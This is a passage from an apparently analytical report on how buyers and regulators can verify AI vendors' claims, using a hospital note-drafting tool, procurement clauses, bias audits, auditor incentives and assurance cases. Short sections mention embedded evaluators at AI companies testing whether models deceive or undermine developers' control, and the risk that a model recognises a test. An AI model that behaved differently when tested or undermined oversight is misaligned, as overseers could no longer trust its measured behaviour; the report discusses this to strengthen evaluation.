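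A fixed limit also makes updates easier to handle. If a new version makes 12 severe errors in 3,000 drafts, the hospital can't be confident that it is worse than the old version, which made 6. But the upper end of the new version's interval is about 0.7 per cent, so it fails the contract. The hospital doesn't have to show that the update is worse, because the vendor has to show that it meets the limit.

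Between tests, the hospital can use the logs to compare drafts with signed notes. If doctors suddenly start correcting more doses, something has probably changed. A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, since the tool may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading the drafts. Reviewing 250 random drafts a month would help distinguish the two and give the hospital another 3,000 reviewed drafts a year.

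### What existing purchasing rules ask for

Several existing documents contain parts of this contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers 17 sample clauses for hospitals and other buyers. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum for federal agencies, covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, has a contract clause for products built on large language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes its main terms.

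| | Sample clauses for hospitals | Federal memorandum | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on errors | Accuracy of "no less than" a percentage that the buyer fills in | Left to the agency | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, with no number |
| Testing | Vendor supplies test results; buyer tests updates | Agency tests with its own data, or closely monitors the vendor's tests | Government may run automated assessments |
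| Updates | 30 days' notice, and the buyer can reject or reverse an update | Encourages performance standards for new versions, or a return to the old one | Notice within seven days of a material change that degrades performance |
| Incident notice | 2 hours if critical, otherwise 24 | Not among the listed terms | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
| Remedy | Service credits for downtime | Encourages payment linked to performance | Government may suspend use at any time |

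The hospital guide asks for test results as well as documents. A hospital should see the vendor's test plans, results and performance thresholds before buying a tool. Before putting the tool into use, it should check how the tool performs on local data and compare this with the vendor's reported results. But the guide says the vendor's own testing may be enough for later low-risk changes. The hospital decides whether an update to a note-drafting tool is low-risk.

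The guide's sample clauses on remedies are weaker than its clauses on testing. The buyer gets a credit for each 0.1 per cent of uptime below the promised level, or about 43 minutes a month, but the sample wording gives no credit for missing the accuracy target, even if the tool leaves allergies out of notes. The sample cap on liability has exceptions for privacy violations and gross negligence, among others, but not for ordinary errors that harm patients. The guide advises against capping damages for patient harm inappropriately, but a hospital that wants this protection has to add it to the sample wording.

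The federal memorandum comes closest to what the hospital needs from a test. Agencies must test proposed products as far as practicable. For independent evaluations, they must use data they define themselves. The vendor should not be able to see this data, and it should resemble the data in actual use. Vendors must provide the access and time for this. If an agency lets the vendor run the tests, it must ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable. A framework claim can't satisfy any of these requirements. However, the memorandum sets no pass mark, and it excludes national security systems and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as ordinary word processors.

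GSA's clause gives the government the right to test, but doesn't oblige it to. Contractors can largely demonstrate their own compliance with paperwork, which the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists as terms passed on to subcontractors, subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence. An agency that never ran its own assessments would therefore receive mostly documents. Still, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy one feature of the clause, its combination of notice of a model change, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. With notice alone, the hospital would know that its old error rate no longer applies, but would have no way to measure the new one.

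The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published a 177-page standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119. IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* argues that traditional government purchasing no longer suits AI. According to IEEE (2025), the standard sets out steps for defining the problem, preparing the solicitation, evaluating vendors and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it. These steps could remind an inexperienced buyer to test, but the standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers a process and not the product.

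The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector. State and local governments can use templates from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that grew out of an initiative by the city of San José. Vendors use the coalition's AI FactSheet to describe their systems, including training data and performance metrics. Like CHAI's model card, it can contain a test result, but the vendor chooses and reports that result. The coalition also publishes standard terms that an agency can attach to its contracts. An agency could copy the reported figure into the contract as a limit, which would give the vendor a reason to report one it can meet.

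### How often hospitals test

Many hospitals report testing some of their AI. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 survey and found that 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had evaluated the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44 per cent had done so for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals therefore used predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

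Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to test. Yet 79 per cent of hospitals with predictive models used ones from their electronic records supplier. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that local testing was less common for these models than for those built in-house. A hospital may assume that a large supplier has already tested its models. The University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model shows why that is risky.

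Newer figures are higher. ASTP (2025), the health department's technology policy office, reports in a federal data brief that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains* reports that 82 per cent evaluated it for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias. Testing may have spread quickly, but the older and newer figures may not be comparable, because Nong and colleagues counted only evaluations on a hospital's own data. ASTP also found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models, so a hospital could count as testing for accuracy after checking one model out of ten.

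These are hospitals' own accounts of their practices, much like a vendor's self-declaration. They don't show how many cases each hospital checked, or whether it ever rejected a tool because of the results. They also concern predictive models, which are easier to test than a note-drafting tool. A hospital can compare a sepsis prediction with the diagnosis already in the patient's record, but somebody has to listen to the consultation to check a note.

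### Small buyers, refusals and repeated tests

At three minutes a draft, two graders would need a combined 300 hours to check 3,000 drafts. If the vendor changed its language model every four months, the checking would take 900 hours a year for one product. A clinic with 10 doctors could not do that much checking, and under the sample terms it could supply only 100 drafts. Even if none of them contained a severe error, the upper end of the interval for the severe error rate would be 3.6 per cent.

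Thirty such clinics could assemble the full sample of 3,000 drafts for a shared test if each contributed 100 drafts and 10 hours of grading. The average across clinics could hide one where the tool does badly, perhaps because its patients speak a dialect the tool handles poorly. But each clinic could also check its own 100 drafts. If the tool made severe errors in 3 per cent of drafts at a clinic, that clinic would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, so its sample would be large enough to catch a serious local problem but not a small one.

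The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests another way to reduce the burden, by having small and rural organisations ask a basic set of questions and leaving the full assessment to larger ones. This is realistic, but the buyers least able to test systems would then rely most on what vendors tell them. A pooled test would give these buyers a result they couldn't produce themselves.

Getting vendors to agree may be harder. The council says hospitals face one-sided contracts and that some vendors refuse to sign hospitals' standard patient privacy agreements. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected even to the federal government's draft GSA clause, including its possible exclusion of open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles". PSC (2026), an association of government contractors,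 asked for a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden.

GSA gave way on several points. It mostly removed the language about unbiased principles and capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25 per cent of the affected order. But the final clause reserves the government's right to assess the models and gives it a broader right to suspend them than the June draft did. So vendors may accept testing if a large enough customer insists on it and compromises on other points. A single hospital has less leverage, but hospitals already buy many supplies through joint purchasing groups, which could put the same test in every contract.

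A vendor's refusal can also be informative. The vendor might have a good reason to reject the 0.5 per cent limit, such as the 26 per cent chance that a good tool would fail the test, and the hospital can respond by offering a larger sample. If the vendor rejects every limit and every sample size, it may not have tested the tool, or may have tested it and disliked the results. The hospital could still run its own trial and keep the contract short.

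Duplicated work is the easiest problem to solve in principle. If 100 hospitals each tested the same version on 3,000 drafts, they would spend 30,000 hours, mostly learning the same thing. If they shared results, many of them could run a smaller local check instead. They could also answer questions that no hospital could answer alone. If three hospitals each had 300 interpreted drafts without a severe error, the upper end of the interval for the severe error rate would be about 0.41 per cent across the combined 900. The tool would then meet the limit for interpreted consultations, provided the hospitals served similar patients and used similar interpreters.

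Contracts can make it harder for buyers to share test results. The council's sample confidentiality clause covers "performance benchmarks" and, according to its explanatory note, test results, so a vendor could argue that a hospital must keep even its own findings secret. Under the federal memorandum, contracts can't stop an agency from disclosing test results internally, but this protection doesn't extend to other buyers. The memorandum also told GSA to set up a shared repository, open only to executive branch agencies, that may include standard clauses and negotiated prices.

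A hospital could fix its own contract by adding a clause that lets either side share the results with other buyers, along with the version tested, the definition of a severe error and how the hospital chose the sample. Other hospitals would need these details to judge whether the result applies to them. The hospital can share them without releasing any patient's recording.

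## Audits that test the system

Hospitals that can't share test results could still use the same outside auditor, which could test a note-drafting tool once and give its findings to every hospital considering the tool. This would spare each hospital most of the 300 hours of grading. But many auditors never run the product. They read the vendor's policies or the records of tests the vendor has already run.

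### Documents, records and running systems

What an auditor can conclude depends on what the vendor hands over.

| What the auditor examines | Access needed | Conclusion it can support | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Policies, risk reports, model cards | The vendor has procedures, and its reasoning holds together | Staff don't follow the procedures, or the documents leave out an awkward result |
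| Records of past tests | Test cases, raw results, logs, the staff who ran the tests | The vendor ran the tests it describes, and they support its figures | The vendor chose easy tests or kept only the good ones |
| The running system | The version customers use, with their settings and realistic inputs | How often the system fails on such inputs, within an interval | The vendor changes the product, the cases are unrepresentative, or the model recognises the test |

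Suppose the vendor of the note-drafting tool reports 6 severe errors in 3,000 drafts. An auditor could confirm from the documents that the test plan was sensible. With access to the drafts and recordings, the auditor could regrade the drafts and might find 8 errors instead of 6. But if the vendor had dropped 500 drafts from a clinic where the tool did badly, the remaining records could still look sound. The auditor could avoid that problem by running the tool on new consultations. Certification audits under ISO/IEC 42001 review documents and a sample of records, so they don't produce their own error rate.

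Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, show how access affects what reviewers can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Reviewers with only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they have to trust the company's description of the evidence. METR had more information when it reviewed an earlier report, including answers to more than two dozen questions. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that a key judgement about the models' capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR would have needed more access to obtain better evidence than the survey.

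Testing a system by running it has limits too. Evaluators of frontier models have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and that much depends on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. An auditor who only sends prompts to the model would learn nothing about the monitoring. Likewise, a low error rate in the hospital's drafts wouldn't show whether doctors still read them. A good audit therefore involves both running the system and reading some documents.

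### How banks validate models

Banks were combining process review with measured results before most AI vendors existed. They use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan, and in 2011 US regulators described how to check those models in a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 three banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

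The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Validation normally happens before the bank first uses a model, and covers the model's assumptions, data and design as well as its results.

Banks then compare predictions with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If a model gives each of 10,000 loans a 2 per cent chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. The probability of 260 or more would be below 0.01 per cent if defaults were independent, but a recession makes many borrowers miss payments at once. If the bank sees 260, the experts have to work out whether the model was flawed or the year was unusually bad, perhaps by comparing the model with others over the same period. Monitoring continues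 for as long as the bank uses the model, because customers, products and markets change.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The vendor may refuse to release its code or data, but the bank should still find out how the model performs and analyse its outcomes.

SR 26-2 has two limitations as guidance for AI. Like the AI RMF, it leaves performance thresholds to the organisation that uses it. It is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, although they can act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. "Consistent with SR 26-2" would therefore be nearly as vague in a brochure as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". A bank that has done outcomes analysis can make a more specific claim, because it has both its models' predictions and the actual results.

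The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, described in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said they would ask for information about these systems, according to KPMG (2026). For now, the guidance covers a lender's model for scoring applicants but not an assistant that summarises files for its underwriters, though the bank is still supposed to govern the assistant in some way.

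The exclusion has some justification, because outcomes analysis is harder for summaries than for credit scores. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so the bank learns whether a score was accurate. If an assistant leaves a debt out of a summary, no later event reveals the omission, and someone has to reread the file to find it. The note-drafting tool has the same problem. A bank could still check a random sample of summaries every month.

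### New York City's bias audits

SR 26-2 lets banks keep their results private. New York City tried a stricter rule for hiring tools with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide on hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios, the measure that Secretariat used for Workday's HiredScore. The ratios compare the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share of each group that scores above the median.

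Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. If a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the employer can still comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5, although other laws against discrimination would apply. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so it wouldn't measure the disparities alleged in Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday.

Small samples also make the ratio unreliable. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose a tool treats two groups identically and selects 30 per cent of applicants. With 100 applicants from each group, there is still roughly a 3 in 10 chance that the ratio will fall below 0.8. With 1,000 from each, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. A published ratio should therefore include a confidence interval, or at least the number of applicants it is based on.

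*Null Compliance*, a study by student investigators, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, or about 5 per cent, so for most employers there was no ratio to dispute. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some will not have used such a tool, and others could have decided that the law didn't cover theirs because a human made the real decision. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider can't distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law.

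In December 2025 the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", citing problems with how the city handled complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection agency had found one problem among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. Nobody has proved 17 violations, but the gap is too wide to put down to a few borderline cases. The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

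The law got the measurement roughly right, but its incentives discouraged employers from publishing. An employer that published a low ratio gave potential plaintiffs evidence to cite, while one that published nothing ran little risk because the city rarely objected. Employers with the worst ratios had the most reason to stay silent, so the few published audits may well come from better tools than average. Chemical companies in the pollution studies had much less room to stay silent, because federal law required every plant above a certain size to report.

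### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a compulsory audit is of little use if the auditor wants to please the company. In most markets, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of changing this arrangement.

The Indian state of Gujarat had required yearly audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But both plants and auditors said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than it cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors hadn't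 taken them.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. Half of them carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent a technical agency to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning.
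- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits. Many of these false readings sat just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to file a false pass. Some auditors worked in both halves of the experiment at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully for the plants under the new system. Because the same people reported differently under different rules, the improvement can't be due only to choosing more honest auditors.

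Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. Truthful reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the effect, though other evidence in the study suggests that tying auditors' pay to accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Still, the experiment was randomised, and it measured how a change in auditing affected the outcome people care about.

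A vendor that wants an attestation today chooses and pays its own assessor, as Workday did with Coalfire and as plants in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. This doesn't show that Coalfire was lenient, and a large assessor has a reputation to protect. But an AI assessor has even more room for leniency than a pollution auditor, because the AI RMF sets no measurable limit that a system could exceed. If someone repeated Coalfire's work and disagreed with the result, they might only have interpreted the framework differently.

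When an audit measures behaviour, repeated checks are practical. Suppose an auditor finds 12 severe errors in 3,000 draft notes, enough for the system to fail under the hospital's contract, but reports only 6, which would let it pass. A second team that regrades 600 randomly chosen drafts has a 74 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six unreported errors. At three minutes a draft, that takes 30 hours. A single missed error wouldn't prove dishonesty, since honest graders miss some, but a pattern across several audits would be hard to explain as honest mistakes. Hospital purchasing groups could hold the central pool and assign the auditors.

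### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most ambitious new audits examine the companies that build frontier models. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and both chief executives endorsed the evaluators' right to publish freely. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that within weeks both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, but outsiders sometimes need information that a company considers secret to judge the risk.

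Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic agrees that this is not ideal and would prefer pooled or government funding. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

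Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions in METR's reports but can no longer veto them, a power it had under the terms that covered Jurkovic and colleagues' review.

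The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company with full control of the text might have removed the part about the threshold, so METR's right to publish seems to have some value.

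However, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to say so, and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent editing because readers at least know which conclusions outsiders can't check.

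OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. OpenAI decides on any request for more access and approves the staff Transluce sends. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will have four months to study whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them in training, in tests or in internal use.

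| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can change the report | Is behaviour tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture has more limited rights to publish than METR | Yes, the plans include adversarial tests of models and safeguards |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | In part; the November assessment drew on internal data about AI's effect on research |
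| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Yes, though the main subject is the quality of OpenAI's own tests |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Both the complaint and the praise seem fair. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because Apollo Research worries about those models most. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will at least receive Transluce's full findings.

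Refusing a fee removes only one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. The companies still choose their evaluators, and OpenAI and Transluce already plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluations that Transluce will use to document its conditions, can't address this pressure. He adds that its check on employment overlooks pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These loopholes could bias a report, but to find out how often that happens, someone would have to repeat a random share of the evaluators' work, as the technical agency did in Gujarat. No company has announced anything similar.

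A hospital would learn little from any of this about its note-drafting tool, even if the tool ran on one of these models. The embedded evaluators are looking for deception, sabotage and runaway research rather than allergies omitted from a patient's notes.

### Assurance levels and application testing

Audits vary widely in length and access, so a buyer or regulator needs a way to tell how thorough one was. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

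The levels rightly grade the audit rather than the system, so an auditor could carry out a deep audit and conclude that the model is dangerous. If a company advertised that it had "achieved" a high level, a customer might mistake the level for a safety score, much as a human-resources manager might misread Workday's two awards. To prevent this, the advertisement would need to include what the auditor found.

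A 2025 pilot in Singapore came closer to what a hospital needs. The AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested finished applications in their actual settings, whereas CHAI's laboratories would have tested health tools if the plan had gone ahead. One of the pilot's main lessons was that testers shouldn't expect suitable test data to exist already. For the note-drafting tool, somebody would have to collect recordings from the clinics, including enough interpreted consultations, before an auditor could grade its drafts.

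## Assurance cases that join claims to evidence

Whether the hospital should let doctors use the note-drafting tool depends partly on how often it makes severe errors, which an auditor could tell the hospital. It also depends on whether doctors correct the drafts and whether the vendor is about to change the model. An assurance case addresses such questions in one structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written assurance cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades, usually calling them "safety cases".

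### The parts of a case

A case starts with a top claim, the statement that the hospital wants to rely on. The context defines the claim's terms and where it applies. An argument explains why several narrower subclaims would together make the top claim true. Each subclaim either splits further or rests on evidence, such as a test result. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them.

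Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, claims are "goals", arguments are "strategies" and items of evidence are "solutions". Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, uses the three terms in its name. Both build on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who pointed out that data support a claim only through a warrant, which is a reason why the data bear on the claim, and that the warrant may itself need backing.

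*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the context specifies which pump, what counts as routine, and that "adequately safe" means reducing every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. Each of three hazards then has its own subclaim. The hospital's measurements concern the steps by which any severe error gets into a patient's record, so dividing its case by those steps is easier than dividing it by hazard, with one branch for wrong doses and another for missing allergies.

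### A case for one hospital

The hospital's top claim is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 signed notes contain a severe error from the tool's draft. The context limits the claim to the hospital's own clinics, the tool version it tested and the contract's definition of a severe error. The argument is that an error reaches the record only if the tool makes it and the doctor misses it, and that the measured rates stay relevant only if nothing important changes unnoticed.

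| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool makes a severe error in fewer than 1 in 200 drafts | 6 severe errors in 3,000 drafts |
| Doctors catch at least 80 per cent of severe errors before signing | A trial with planted errors |
| The hospital would soon notice a large rise in errors | A monthly review of 250 random drafts |
| Doctors use only the version that the hospital tested | Logs showing which version wrote each draft |

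The interval for the tool's error rate runs up to 0.44 per cent. To measure how often doctors catch errors, the hospital could plant one severe error in a draft for each of 100 doctors, with software that removes any planted error before the note enters the record. If the doctors catch 90, the 95 per cent interval for their catch rate is 82 to 95 per cent, so they miss at most about 18 per cent. Multiplying 0.44 per cent by 18 per cent gives 0.08 per cent, which is within the limit of 0.1 per cent. Each bound has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being too optimistic, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5 per cent.

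The hospital could instead test the top claim directly, by checking whether the six errors were still in the signed notes. But even if doctors had corrected all six, the upper end of the interval for 0 in 3,000 would be 0.12 per cent, just over the limit. A direct test would need about 3,700 notes with no severe errors, and the hospital would have to repeat it whenever something changed. With the assurance case, the hospital can see which piece of evidence a change affects and redo only that piece.

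### Where the attestation belongs

Suppose the vendor also has an attestation that it follows the AI RMF, and that the assessor looked at how the vendor controls new releases. The hospital could place the attestation below the subclaim about versions, because a working procedure for recording releases and notifying customers makes the version numbers in the logs more likely to be right.

Hawkins separates risk arguments from confidence arguments. Every claim in a risk argument is about a property of the system that plays a direct role in causing or preventing a hazard. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust the risk argument, such as the quality of a process or the competence of staff. The attestation belongs in the confidence argument. Hawkins warns that cases which mix the two tend to ramble and obscure the main argument. A vendor could easily write such a case by covering governance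 at length and errors only briefly.

The attestation can't support the top claim directly because no good warrant links the two. The hospital would have to assume that when a vendor follows the AI RMF, severe errors from its tool reach fewer than 1 in 1,000 signed notes. NIST set no such limit, no published study supports the assumption, and the vendor's assessor never watched this hospital's doctors check a draft. If the attestation lapsed, the hospital could still compare the logs with the version it tested, but no attestation could replace the error test.

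### Three defeaters

Hawkins distinguishes a rebuttal, evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, a reason to think the support for a claim is inadequate. The hospital's case faces at least three undercutting challenges.

The hospital has only 300 drafts from consultations held through an interpreter, so the error rate for them could be as high as 1.2 per cent. If doctors miss 18 per cent of errors, as many as 0.2 per cent of the signed notes could contain one, which is twice the limit. The top claim could still be true on average across the hospital, so the hospital has to decide whether it wants the claim to hold for these patients too. If it does, a sample large enough to show that interpreted consultations meet the contract's 0.5 per cent limit would also be enough to support the top claim for them, since 18 per cent of 0.5 per cent is 0.09 per cent. Until then, the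 hospital can change the context to exclude these consultations, provided doctors don't use the tool for them.

A model update would put the test results out of date. The hospital would address this with the repeat test in the contract and logs showing that no doctor used the new version before it passed. It may also have to repeat the trial with planted errors, because a new model might make the same number of mistakes but write them more fluently, so that doctors notice fewer of them.

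Doctors may also stop reading the drafts closely. Kroll and colleagues write that people are generally ineffective as backups to automation, because those who aren't in active control become complacent and lose track of what is happening. At the measured rate, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would encounter a severe error about once every 25 working days, which gives little reason to stay alert. The trial can't establish whether doctors' attention lapses in normal use if they knew it was under way. If the tool's error rate is at the upper end of its interval, the top claim fails once doctors miss more than about 23 per cent of severe errors.

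The hospital would get better evidence by planting errors without warning during ordinary clinics, several months after the tool's introduction and with the same safeguard for patients. It could also record how long doctors keep each draft open. A doctor who signs a two-page note after four seconds hasn't read it, but keeping the draft open for two minutes doesn't prove that the doctor read it, because they may have been on the telephone.

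### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the hospital is 95 per cent sure of each of its four subclaims. If they are independent and the top claim needs all of them, the chance that all four are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

To be 95 per cent sure of all four, the hospital would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each.

Real subclaims are seldom independent, because one event can undermine several of them. An unannounced model update would make the subclaim about versions false, and might also raise the error rate and make errors harder to spot. The chance that all four subclaims are true would be 95 per cent if they always failed together and 80 per cent if no two ever did, so the figure of 81 per cent is close to the worst case.

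Dependence is a more serious problem within the argument itself. The hospital got 0.08 per cent by assuming that doctors miss real errors about as often as planted ones. But the tool may make most of its severe errors in noisy consultations at the end of a long clinic, when doctors are tired. If doctors missed 30 per cent of those errors, the upper figure would rise to 0.13 per cent, and the evidence would no longer support the top claim.

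It is also unclear how anyone would arrive at a number like 95 per cent for a subclaim about version control, since nobody has sampled anything. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in a whole case would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents mostly offered an example in which the answer looked plausible. The calculation is a useful warning that small doubts add up, but the hospital shouldn't report "81 per cent safe" to its board.

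### Clinical safety cases in England

The National Health Service (NHS) in England already has standards that call for safety cases for health software. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to run a clinical risk management process, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A companion standard, DCB0160, covers the organisations that use the software. This division suits the note-drafting tool, because the vendor knows how it built the product, but only the hospital can find out whether its doctors read the drafts.

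NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that tracks each hazard from discovery to monitoring. These must be good enough for the organisation deploying the software to make its own informed risk assessment. A hospital therefore gets more information than a statement of alignment would provide, though a supplier could still fill the log with weak evidence.

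The standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018, before tools like this one were common. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, they don't adequately address the risks of AI and "ambient voice technologies", which include tools that listen to consultations. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all wanted the requirements to stay mandatory but considered the current means of enforcing them insufficient. Health and care bodies only have to "have regard to" the current versions. Newer legislation would let NHS England make revised standards binding, including on IT suppliers. The consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

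### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and met a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

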